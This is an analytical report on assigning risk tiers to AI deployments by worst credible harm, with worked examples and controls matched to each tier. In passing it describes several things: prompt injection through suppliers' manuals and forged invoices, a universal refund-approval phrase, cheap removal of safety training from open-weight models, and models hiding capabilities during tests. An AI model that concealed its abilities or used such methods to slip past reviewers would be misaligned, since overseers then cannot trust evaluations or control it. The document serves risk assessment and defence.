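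Suppose the coding agent has made 500 releases in a year without a blackout. When an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% interval for its probability at 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 0.6% per release, or an average of three blackouts in another 500 releases. If each blackout costs $400 million, next year's expected loss is between almost nothing and $1.2 billion. Because the probability is so uncertain, someone could use expected loss to justify any tier.

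More data would narrow the range for ordinary errors but not for attacks. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these probabilities the central unsolved problem in their approach, because a competent attacker works to make past frequencies misleading.

Caputo and colleagues recognise that some risks are unsuitable for calculation. They think the severity of losing control of an AI system is very hard to estimate, and that damage to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative. For these risks they would base tiers on scenarios, assigning the top tier to a scenario that fully comes true and lower tiers to partial versions of it. If that is also impossible, they would base tiers on capabilities.

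They regard cybersecurity as a good candidate for quantification. The field has established methods and incident reports, and they expect AI to break into weak systems before well-protected ones, so minor harms would give warning of major ones. That expectation looks weaker than it did when they published the memo in June 2025, because by August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model could attack many well-protected systems without human help. Incident reports from the previous year would have been a poor guide to what such a model might do.

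The memo also recommends a safety buffer, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are worse and in the higher tiers. For the coding agent, it would have to cover the whole range up to $1.2 billion, which would put the agent in the top tier. Worst-case classification also puts the agent in the top tier, without the need to calculate a buffer.

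### The three deployments under every rule

ARC's dimensions show how much detail a single tier can conceal. Here is one reasonable set of scores, assuming that engineers review only the coding agent's exceptional releases:

| ARC dimension | CV tool | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (actions that set off others) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
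| Action authority | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Blast radius | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence (memory) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation (harm from combining data) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Data egress (ways for data to leave) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **2.25** | **2.00** |

The other rules need a few more assumptions. In the weighted formula, the CV tool scores 5 for impact and 1 for autonomy, and it has one read-only tool. The chatbot scores 3 for impact and 5 for autonomy, and its tools, which look up orders and update its memory, score 3 in total.

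The expected losses use invented annual probabilities. The CV tool has a 10% chance of causing a $200,000 discrimination claim. The chatbot has a 2% chance of a $3 million leak, in addition to its $80,000 in delivery errors. The chance of a $400 million blackout is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The middle tier runs from $100,000 to $1 million.

| Rule or scheme | CV tool | Coding agent | Chatbot |
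|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| ARC, highest score | Top | Top | Top |
| Average of ARC scores, in equal thirds | Lowest | Middle | Middle |
| Weighted formula | Lowest (3.2) | Middle (28) | Lowest (10.2) |
| Expected loss | Lowest ($20,000) | Lowest to top ($40,000 to $4 million) | Middle ($140,000) |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Probably high-risk | Transparency duties |
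| Bank materiality, by the operator's own loss | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| AI developers' thresholds | Probably below | Probably below | Probably above |
| Worst credible harm | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 3 |

The bank row uses only the idea of materiality from the American guidance, because the guidance itself excludes generative and agentic AI. The row grades each operator's loss on the money scale used for worst credible harm.

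**The CV tool** ranks highest in schemes where the tier depends on subject matter. The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and ARC gives 3 for regulated data, which includes CVs wherever data protection law covers them. The tool ranks low in the weighted formula because a manager makes the decisions, and low on expected loss because a small firm faces few claims. Its moderate FIPS 199 rating reflects the theft or alteration of CVs and would be the same if the tool's rankings were perfectly fair. It is level 2 on worst credible harm because one firm's applicants can lose opportunities, but the wider labour market isn't affected. A tool that screened applicants for thousands of employers could reach a higher level, but its EU classification would stay the same.

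**The coding agent** is in the top tier, or its equivalent, under every rule that takes the maximum of the possible harms. Averaging moves it out of the top tier because it doesn't control other agents or combine personal data, though neither fact would reduce the harm from a blackout. Under the weighted formula, it falls half a point short of the top tier because engineers review its exceptional releases. Expected loss gives no usable answer. Bank materiality counts the company's $2.4 million in lost sales, before any lawsuits, but not its customers' $400 million in losses. The developers' thresholds apply to the model, which is an old one. The EU classification depends on whether the agent counts as a safety component.

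**The chatbot** changes tier the most from one scheme to another. It is probably above a developer's threshold because the retailer bought the strongest model it could, and ARC puts it in the top tier for six reasons, including its memory. The weighted formula puts it in the lowest tier because the chatbot can change almost nothing and the formula counts only financial and operational harm as impact. The EU AI Act doesn't list customer service. FIPS 199 rates a leak of health information as moderate because it would cause significant harm but probably no deaths.

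The chatbot's memory, which holds intimate details about 20,000 people, is also the reason it ranks above the CV tool on worst credible harm. If the retailer limited the memory to order numbers and preferred language, the worst outcome would be little more than a run of wrong delivery dates, and the chatbot would fall to level 1, below the CV tool. It would still score 3 for memory under ARC, because that score depends on how long an agent remembers things and not on what they are.

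### Severity for the tier, likelihood for the order of work

The most defensible way to combine severity and likelihood is to set the tier by the severity grade of the worst credible harm, and then use likelihood to decide which systems in the tier get attention first. NIST's control *RA-2 Security Categorization* is a precedent for ranking within a tier, because it lets agencies that want more detail divide moderate-impact systems into three sub-categories. The control doesn't require agencies to base the sub-categories on likelihood, but FIPS 199 says that agencies should use its categories together with information about threats and vulnerabilities.

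Suppose the electricity company has four top-tier systems and one review team, which needs a month for each. The team could ask:

- Can outsiders edit anything the system reads?
- Has the system had any near misses?
- Has its model or its permissions changed since the last review?

The coding agent gets the first review because it reads suppliers' manuals and engineers have already caught faults in its drafts. A system that reads only the company's own sensors and hasn't changed in two years can wait until the fourth month. All four systems must have the top tier's required controls before they run, so misjudging the likelihood of harm delays a review without removing a safeguard.

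This use of likelihood requires only a ranking. The team doesn't need to know whether the chance of a blackout is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, only which systems are more exposed than others. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in manuals, the team can reorder the systems the same day without reclassifying any of them.

The company should also keep the separate grades on record. A single tier is convenient for deciding who must approve a system, but the separate grades are more useful for choosing its controls. The committee that sets security rules for US national security systems rejected the high-water mark for them, so those systems keep separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability (CNSS, 2014). The power system at the military base could then have the strictest protection against tampering without also needing the strictest secrecy.

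### Objections to the combination

Tiering by maximum harm looks wasteful when the probabilities are well known. If one system reliably costs its users $5 million a year and another has a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a $2 billion loss, their expected annual losses are $5 million and $2,000. Yet the second system is in the top tier and the first is two tiers below it. Counting accumulated harm would move the first system up after a couple of years, but the second would still get far more scrutiny than its expected loss justifies.

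If the one-in-a-million figure is reliable, the objection is right. The combination makes sense for AI agents because such figures usually aren't reliable, and the person who supplies them often wants a lower tier. A company could make an exception where it has long experience with a stable system and an outsider has checked the estimate. It should then use the upper end of the estimated range.

Incentives are a harder problem. Caputo and colleagues would let a safeguard move a system into a lower tier by making harm less likely. Under the combination, the electricity company could spend $1 million on better tests and cut the chance of a faulty release by 90%, but its agent would stay in the top tier. The company's only reward within the scheme would be a later place in the review queue, so some companies will conclude that the tests aren't worth buying.

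The combination does reward the company for limiting the damage. If the release server let the agent update only one of eight equal plants, and engineers had to release the software to the others independently, the largest blackout the agent could cause would fall from 1.25 million person-days to about 156,000, which is level 3. The company therefore has more incentive to limit what an agent can do than to improve how it behaves, even when better behaviour would prevent more harm for the same money.

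Connected systems are a problem for any rule based on the maximum. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) reported that impact ratings made sense but were becoming harder to apply soundly. If an intruder can get from a minor system to a critical one, the minor system should arguably have the critical one's rating. If a company's agents share accounts and networks, most of them could end up in the top tier. The company would then have to rank them almost entirely by likelihood, using its weakest estimates. Better estimates would not move any agents to lower tiers, but giving 40 agents separate accounts with narrow permissions could move most of them.

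## General-purpose models without a fixed use

Setting a tier by the worst credible harm requires tracing a particular deployment. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't do this for most deployments, because its customers haven't built them yet. One customer might use the model to draft birthday messages, another to pay invoices, and a third to release software to power plants. The model's worst case is therefore the worst case of the most dangerous deployment someone could credibly build with it.

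*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smaller version of this problem inside companies. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before release, and nobody can write that list for an agent meant to do whatever staff ask. Many such agents never get past the experimental stage, because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. Companies usually solve this by restricting the agent's actions until they can list them all. A developer with thousands of customers can't do the same and still sell a general-purpose model.

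### Model, deployment, or both

One option is to classify only the model, based on its capabilities, as developers do with their thresholds. But this leaves out what the model is connected to, as the coding agent's low capability ranking showed.

Classifying only the deployment avoids that error. Liu and colleagues do this in ARC, where none of the twelve dimensions measures the model's capability. They also work out a level of agency for each system, but it doesn't directly affect the tier. A company could therefore replace an agent's model with one that can break into well-protected systems and keep the same tier, even though the new model might get past limits that the old one couldn't.

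It is better to classify both the model and its deployment. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes deployment as the stage that binds a model's capability to authority, and permissions as the point "where abstract capability turns into blast radius". The model's tier then sets an upper limit on the harm its skills could cause, and the deployment's access determines how much of that harm is possible.

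### One model in two deployments

Suppose a bank buys a model that, according to the developer's tests, could help a novice make a known biological weapon and could break into well-protected computer systems. The model's ceiling is level 4. The bank uses it in a public chatbot that answers questions about fees and opening hours, with no memory and no access to accounts. The bank also uses it in the payment agent that can send $5 million at a time. The agent's only tool is a payment form.

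| Possible harm | Chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | Adds nothing to what the developer's own app offers | The public can't talk to it |
| Breaking into other systems | Advice only, as above | It can't run code or contact other systems |
| Sending money to criminals | No access to payments | $300 million in the earlier example |
| **Worst credible harm** | **Level 1** (wrong answers about fees) | **Level 3** |

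The bank's chatbot could pass on dangerous advice about the weapon, but if the developer offers the same model with the same filters to everyone, closing the chatbot wouldn't stop people from getting that advice elsewhere. That harm therefore counts toward the model's tier, and the developer has to address it once for all customers. The retailer's chatbot stays at level 3 for the same reason. If the bank had privileged access to a restricted model, or to a version with fewer filters, its chatbot would give people a new way to get the advice, so it would be level 4.

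A daily cap of $5 million in the payment system would lower the payment agent to level 2, provided the bank would notice a problem within a day. Letting the agent run code and contact outside systems would instead raise it to level 4, because it could then use the model's hacking skills.

Replacing the model with a much weaker one wouldn't lower the payment agent's level at all, since a forged invoice can fool a weak model too. The ceiling therefore applies only to harms that require skill. Knight Capital's losses required none. A deployment's level needs two steps:

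level from skill = the lower of the model's ceiling and what the deployment's access adds

deployment's level = the higher of the level from skill and the level from authority alone

The coding agent's skill alone might put it only at level 2, because its model is old, but its authority to release software is enough for level 4.

The developer can best assess the ceiling, and whoever connects the model to tools can best assess its access. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. They point out that the EU AI Act's roles don't clearly cover a company that builds only the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. If a consultancy built the bank's payment agent, the developer might never see the tools, and the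 bank might not understand how the harness works.

### The reach of a text-only channel

A model that only produces text can still cause severe harm, because people act on its answers. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of triage assistants that make recommendations and route and flag patients. A harmful recommendation becomes irreversible when someone acts on it before a clinician reviews it. Nagaraj and Lee measure an assistant's reach by the number of patients its recommendations influence in a shift.

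When a general-purpose model is classified by the worst harm it can cause, a single malicious user can matter more than thousands of patients. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A model can provide that help through text alone. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

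This reach includes whatever an answer lets each user do that they couldn't do without it. Instructions found in every library add nothing, but a correct diagnosis of why someone's experiment keeps failing might add a lot. An operator can shorten this reach by limiting the model's output. If software outside the model limits the bank's chatbot to 300 approved replies, the chatbot can't pass on any other information from the model.

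### Why a failed test doesn't prove a model is safe

Evidence about what a model can do can rule out a harm. If a path to a blackout requires the model to find an unknown flaw in a control system, and the model can't do that, the path isn't credible. But a model that fails a test of this ability might still succeed under other conditions.

One of those conditions is how much computing the testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on five benchmarks, with much larger token budgets than usual and repeated answer submissions allowed.

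| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

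The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The cybersecurity results matter more for a worst-case tier. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not measure the most they could do. Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, so testing at a fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

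In half of the runs on the five benchmarks, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. This raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Feedback affects which harms the scores can rule out, because someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but someone making a pathogen may not.

The harness can matter even more than the budget. Riegler and colleagues put a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, into a pipeline with hand-written tools for finding software flaws, and the pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-written parts, the same model found none that a crash could confirm. Most of the capability came from the pipeline, so the model itself was not a skilled hacker. But a developer that tested only the bare model would not have learned what a customer could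 build with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that doesn't describe the test's tools and prompts is "just a claim about a testing configuration".

A model might also hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that tests of behaviour can't set an upper limit on capability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Trying harder to draw out the ability doesn't solve this, though an evaluator better at telling the two apart can. The result concerns what is possible in principle and isn't evidence that any particular model is hiding something.

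A success in a test should therefore raise the ceiling at once, while a failure should lower it only if scores have stopped rising with the budget and the testers have tried the kinds of tools that customers would add. The cut-off for credible harms applies here too, so the fact that somebody can imagine a better harness isn't enough to keep a model's ceiling high. A rising score or a successful harness for a similar model is evidence that someone could close the gap, but a small model that scores near zero at every budget doesn't belong in the top tier. Where the evidence is unclear, removing a tool lowers a deployment's level more reliably than trying to prove that the model couldn't misuse it.

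### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that China has embraced such models, and that researchers say this is closing its capability gap with the United States. Open-weight models let a hospital keep patient data on its own servers and let outside researchers examine how a model works. But once a developer has published the weights, it can't see who uses the model, limit what the model connects to, or recall it.

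When a developer decides whether to release a general-purpose model, the classification depends mostly on the model's capabilities. Someone may eventually connect the model to any existing tool, so the developer can't rely on restricted access to keep harm below the worst those capabilities allow. A hospital that runs the model without an internet connection can still classify its own deployment by the worst harm the model could cause there.

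Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could make a model do by training its weights further, rather than what the model does as released. Most users couldn't do this training themselves, but they could download a version that a professional team had stripped of its safeguards and published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing.

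Wallace and colleagues tried this kind of assessment before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, and then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

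This is much better evidence than a test of the public version, but it is still not an upper bound on what the model can do. Attackers might have better data, and harnesses keep improving after the release. Riegler and colleagues describe software that automatically redesigned the harness around an open-weight model for a week on 192 processors. The system found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. A developer that had tested the model with an ordinary harness might have underestimated what it could do, and could not have withdrawn it after release.

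Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and sort models into three zones for release. In the green zone, the developer can release the model fully, even after accounting for versions without safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. They give the example of GLM-5.3, whose weights were released only after vetted security partners had tested it and other users had gained access through a hosted service. Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so it had an interest in showing that staged release works.

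The framework also lets the threshold depend on how well a society could withstand the harm. This makes sense for a service that operates in one country, but downloaded weights cross borders, so a worst-case classifier would have to consider the least prepared society they could reach. Tse and colleagues also compare a release with what is already available, as OpenAI did. They acknowledge that this comparison can make each release look acceptable even as small increases in risk add up to a large one.

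### The MAIAM axes

MAIAM's tiers determine who may use an AI system. Tier 1, for learning, is open to anyone. Tier 2, for research and development, has controls such as registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3, for frontier systems, admits only vetted organisations and rules out public weights. Toh and Jain, who propose the scheme, assign a system the highest tier that any of four axes indicates:

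| Axis | Evidence | What points to Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training computation, benchmarks, tests of dangerous skills | Capabilities at or near the frontier |
| Autonomy | Five levels, from 0 to 4 | Long periods of delegated authority, or acquiring resources |
| Domain consequence | The field the system serves | Fields such as biological design, defence or critical infrastructure |
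| Usage and safety | Declared purpose, durability of safeguards | Operational use in those fields, or autonomous operation |

The coding agent would be in Tier 3 because it controls critical infrastructure, even though its model is old. This is a clear improvement on classifying systems by capability alone. The retailer's chatbot would probably also be in Tier 3 because its model is strong, but it isn't clear whether the retailer's customers would need vetting as well as the retailer. Relying on declared purpose is also safer here than under the EU AI Act, because a declared purpose can raise a system's tier but can't lower it below the tier its capability requires.

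The domain axis works for deployments but not for models. Toh and Jain would give a system specialised for a high-consequence field a higher tier than an equally capable general-purpose system. But a general model that designs viruses as well as a specialised one has a worst case at least as bad, because it can do the same work and may also help with the rest of an attack. The problem comes from using one tier for both models and the agents built on them. Rating models on capability and deployments on autonomy and domain would fix it.

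The axes also have no numerical cut-offs except those borrowed from elsewhere, and the paper's curves relating capability to access are illustrative, so two regulators could place the same system in different tiers. Toh and Jain reasonably want independent bodies to define the boundaries, but until those bodies do, nobody can test whether the scheme sorts systems consistently.

### When many deployments fail together

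Suppose 4,000 shops use an assistant that can issue refunds, all built on the same model. Each shop's payment system caps refunds at $5,000 a day, and each shop would notice a problem within a day. Every shop correctly puts its assistant in level 1. Then someone publishes a phrase that makes the model approve any refund, and criminals use it everywhere on the same day:

4,000 × $5,000 = $20 million

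That is level 3. Each deployment could cause only minor harm, but the model they share has a much worse worst case, so it needs a separate entry in the classification.

A shared model can also become unavailable. In June 2026, a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, and that access returned about three weeks later. Any deployment that depended on one of them and had no substitute would have stopped working, whatever its tier.

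Nagaraj and Lee show why adding more agents doesn't spread this risk. They divide each agent's loss into two parts:

agent's loss = exposure × common shock + the agent's own loss

The common shock, such as a bad model update, costs *M* if it happens and nothing otherwise. Its probability is *p*. The agents' own losses are independent of each other and of the shock, and the average exposure is 1. Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases. As the number of agents grows, good and bad luck in the agents' own losses cancel out, but the shock remains:

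worst-5% average → *M* × *p* ÷ 0.05 + average own loss

In their illustration, *M* is 1, *p* is 3%, and the average own loss is 0.15, so the result is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The expected loss over all cases is only 0.18. The same values, with the exponential distribution they use for the agents' own losses, give these worst-5% averages:

| Number of agents | Without a common shock | With a common shock |
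|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Going from one agent to 100 removes most of the excess loss when the agents fail independently. With a common shock, the average stays near 0.75 however many agents the company adds, and the total loss grows with each one.

The result depends heavily on the average exposure. If a flaw affected only one deployment in five, the exposure would be 0.2 and the worst-5% average would approach 0.27. The 3% probability is also invented. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fleet of agents may have had at most one such event in its history. For a worst-case tier, the important estimate is how many deployments one flaw could affect.

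Using several models reduces exposure to any one of them, but it may not be enough. In another calculation, Nagaraj and Lee assume that the agents share no model but copy each other more under stress. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is then 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. They call the assumption about stress a conjecture that no experiment has tested, so this is a weaker reason for concern than a shared model.

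A shared flaw is easier to correct when the developer hosts the model, because one update reaches every customer. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues note, each downstream developer has to choose to install the fix. In either case, the flaw's total cost is hard to work out. None of the 4,000 shops could discover the $20 million loss by examining only its own assistant, and the model's developer might know how many shops use the model but not how much each assistant can refund.

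## Matching controls to tiers and keeping the classification correct

A deployment's tier should determine which controls it must have before anyone uses it. A company could set the requirements below for the four levels of worst credible harm. Each level includes the requirements of all lower levels, and the "owner" is the manager responsible for the system.

| Level | Before release | In use | Who approves |
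|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Entry in a register of AI systems, basic tests | Logs and spot checks | The owner |
| 2. Serious | Tests for misuse and takeover, a working off switch | Regular review of a sample, alerts for known problems | The owner and someone from another team |
| 3. Severe | Independent review of the trace, hard limits outside the model | Continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown | An independent risk team |
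| 4. Catastrophic | Validation by an outside organisation, evidence that narrower access wouldn't do the job | Regular attempts to break the limits | The board |

Spot checks suit level 1 because they find common errors with little effort. If a chatbot gives a wrong delivery date in 2% of conversations, someone who reads 150 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it reveals private information in one conversation in 10,000, the same reader has a 1.5% chance of finding a case. A company can tolerate finding the first problem late, but the second needs a limit that works before anyone has seen a failure.

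Liu and colleagues recommend similar controls for their top tier, including continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly approval by the board. At any tier, the company should not deploy a system until the required controls are running and the company can justify the remaining risk. If the electricity company's automatic shutdown won't be ready until March, the company has to delay the coding agent until then or run it without permission to release software.

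### When review and rollback aren't enough

Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about which controls can work against irreversible harm. Their model has three kinds of control: review that catches harmful actions, measures that reverse or contain the damage, and prevention, which makes an action impossible. The company sets a limit on the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Without any prevention, that average can't fall below a certain floor:

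average loss in the worst 1% ≥ smallest catastrophic loss × (chance of a catastrophic action ÷ 1%)

This version holds when the chance is no more than 1%. In their illustration, a catastrophic action costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.594% of sessions under the worst conditions they consider:

$50,000 × (0.594% ÷ 1%) = $29,700

The company's limit is $2,500, so no amount of review or rollback can meet it. The simulated average was even higher, about $148,000, because most catastrophic losses were well above the minimum. In the cheapest design that met all the limits, prevention removed about 99% of the catastrophic harm, although it cost more per unit than the other controls. The figures are invented, but a designer could do the same calculation for a real agent before building it.

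The result also depends on how the company expresses its limit. If it instead uses the 99th percentile, the loss that 99% of sessions stay below, a catastrophe that happens in fewer than 1% of sessions may not affect the figure at all. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, enough review and rollback brought the 99th percentile under $2,500, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never fell below that amount.

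The theorem assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. The proof is then short, because unlimited review and rollback can remove every other loss but can't reduce the catastrophic ones. The assumption holds for an agent that sends money immediately, since a reviewer sees the payment only after it has gone, but not for a payment system that holds each transfer until someone approves it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and describe the result as a claim about the design of a system's controls that a company has to defend case by case.

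If review blocks a share *q* of catastrophic actions, the floor falls to (1 − *q*) times its original value, and review can replace some of the prevention. To bring $29,700 down to $2,500, reviewers would have to block about 92% of catastrophic actions. For the simulated $148,000, they would have to block about 98%, with no allowance for any other loss. Reviewers might manage that for a dozen large payments a day, but probably not for 200 software updates they know only from the agent's summaries. An attacker would also choose actions that reviewers are likely to miss.

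Even fairly good review can let many failures through at scale. In a simulation where review could block catastrophic actions, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still ended in one. At a million sessions a year, that is 660 irreversible failures. Better review can help a company justify deploying a system, but it doesn't lower the system's worst-case tier.

### Lowering a tier by redesign

A company that finds the controls too expensive can redesign the system so that its worst outcome is smaller. For irreversible actions, Nagaraj and Lee recommend either withholding the permission from the agent or sending the action through a separate, non-AI process with its own authorisation. The bank's payment agent, which lost $300 million in the earlier example, could change in four ways:

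| Change | Payment agent | What it prevents | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Pays only suppliers on a list it can't edit | Payments to a criminal's new account | Someone lets the agent add suppliers to save time |
| Cap an amount | $5 million a day in total | Larger losses, if the bank notices within a day | The cap covers one bank account and the agent can use three |
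| Delay execution | Payments wait a day, and the system cancels any without a matching purchase order | Payments for goods nobody ordered | The agent can also create purchase orders |
| Separate credentials | The account for payments can't freeze customers' accounts | Customers losing access to their money | An administrator merges the two accounts |

A delay lowers the tier only if it includes a check for problems. If payments wait a day and then go out unless someone objects, the bank still loses the money if nobody reviews them. The delay must also be long enough for the problem to appear. The electricity company could release each update to one plant and wait a week before continuing, but a week in October would not reveal a fault that appears only in extreme cold.

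Separating credentials doesn't help if the same agent holds all of them. If the company replaced the coding agent's single account with eight, one for each plant, the agent could still cause the same blackout.

Some of these limits would create very little extra work. The bank's invoices total $20 million a month, or roughly $1 million per working day, so a $5 million cap would rarely stop a genuine payment, and staff could send the exceptions themselves. Taking away the coding agent's release permission would create more work, because engineers would have to release every update.

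Before the agent moves to a lower tier, someone outside its team should try to break the new limit, for example by having the agent attempt payments of $5.1 million in one day. The register should also name the limit that the lower tier depends on. Otherwise, an engineer might remove that limit two years later without knowing that it was the reason for the classification.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

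In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, as Sunil reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

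The list of treatments the system can prescribe limits how severe the harm can be, while the physicians mainly make harm less likely. The list includes only topical treatments, so the system can't prescribe isotretinoin capsules, which treat severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. A severe allergic reaction to a cream could still put someone in hospital, so the system is probably level 2. It stays at that level at every stage because the list is the same for the 501st patient as for the first.

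The first two stages can show whether the system usually makes sensible choices, but they are too small to show that serious reactions are rare. If none of the first 100 patients has one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual rule of thumb. If none of the first 500 does, the upper limit is 0.6%. That uncertainty is tolerable for skin creams, but the same schedule would be inadequate for a system that prescribes blood thinners, because even a rare mistake with those drugs can kill.

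A parallel pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions makes each step depend on results. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the system must match their decisions more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, with more than 99% agreement required, and then check a monthly sample.

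This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. It is a better rule than counting patients alone, but a renewal that a physician would have delayed by a week counts the same as one that could cause a dangerous drug interaction. A single disagreement as serious as the latter should be enough to stop oversight from loosening.

### When to classify a system again

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is a snapshot, and they advise repeating it when a system gets new integrations or access to different data. Four events should always require a new classification:

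| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The retailer lets its chatbot issue refunds | Everything the tool can change |
| New credential | The payment agent gets access to a second bank account | Everything the credential permits, and whether existing caps cover it |
| New downstream user | A job board starts using the CV tool's rankings for thousands of employers | How many people a bad ranking could affect |
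| New model version | A supplier updates the model behind the coding agent | The model's skills, and limits that relied on it lacking them |

Companies are most likely to miss a new model version, because a supplier can update a hosted model without the customer doing anything. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an update can change the likelihood, severity and reach of a harmful action at once. They recommend validating the agent again after each update. The company therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of changes. Nagaraj and Lee also treat a new kind of attack as a reason to repeat the analysis, even if the system hasn't changed.

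Some systems move up a level gradually. The retailer's chatbot might have been level 2 when it held intimate details about only 50 customers. It would have reached level 3 as that number grew into the thousands, even without a new tool, credential, user or model. Numerical triggers can catch this, for example by requiring a new classification whenever the number of people in the memory doubles. A yearly review of level 3 and 4 systems is useful for catching changes that the triggers miss.

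Relying on staff to report these events is risky. The system that issues credentials could instead withhold new ones from an agent until the register contains an updated classification. This will annoy staff who need access urgently, so the company needs someone who can classify a small change within a day.

### Who assigns the tier and who can overrule it

The owner knows the most about the system's tools and users but also has to pay for the controls, so the owner should supply the facts and someone else should assign the tier. Nagaraj and Lee adapt an arrangement from banking that divides the work among three groups. The team that deploys an agent is responsible for its controls, a separate risk team keeps the register and sets the standard for testing, and internal auditors check both. The people who challenge a classification also need the authority to block deployment.

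Different people should also set the limits for different kinds of harm. Nagaraj and Lee suggest the finance department for money, the security or privacy office for data, and the compliance department for legal breaches. Only the board or a company-wide risk committee should be able to accept more harm to customers' privacy in exchange for lower financial losses.

Any reviewer should be able to raise a system's tier immediately, but lowering it should require evidence and a second person's approval. A dangerous system in too low a tier can run without the controls it needs, while a month in too high a tier usually causes a delay. Making tiers easier to raise than to lower makes overclassification more likely, so system owners should be able to appeal and get an answer by a fixed date.

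An earlier case in Utah shows that a state can expand its AI pilots despite experts' objections when those experts can't overrule it. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic start using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that in an April letter the medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). By October, Utah had added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

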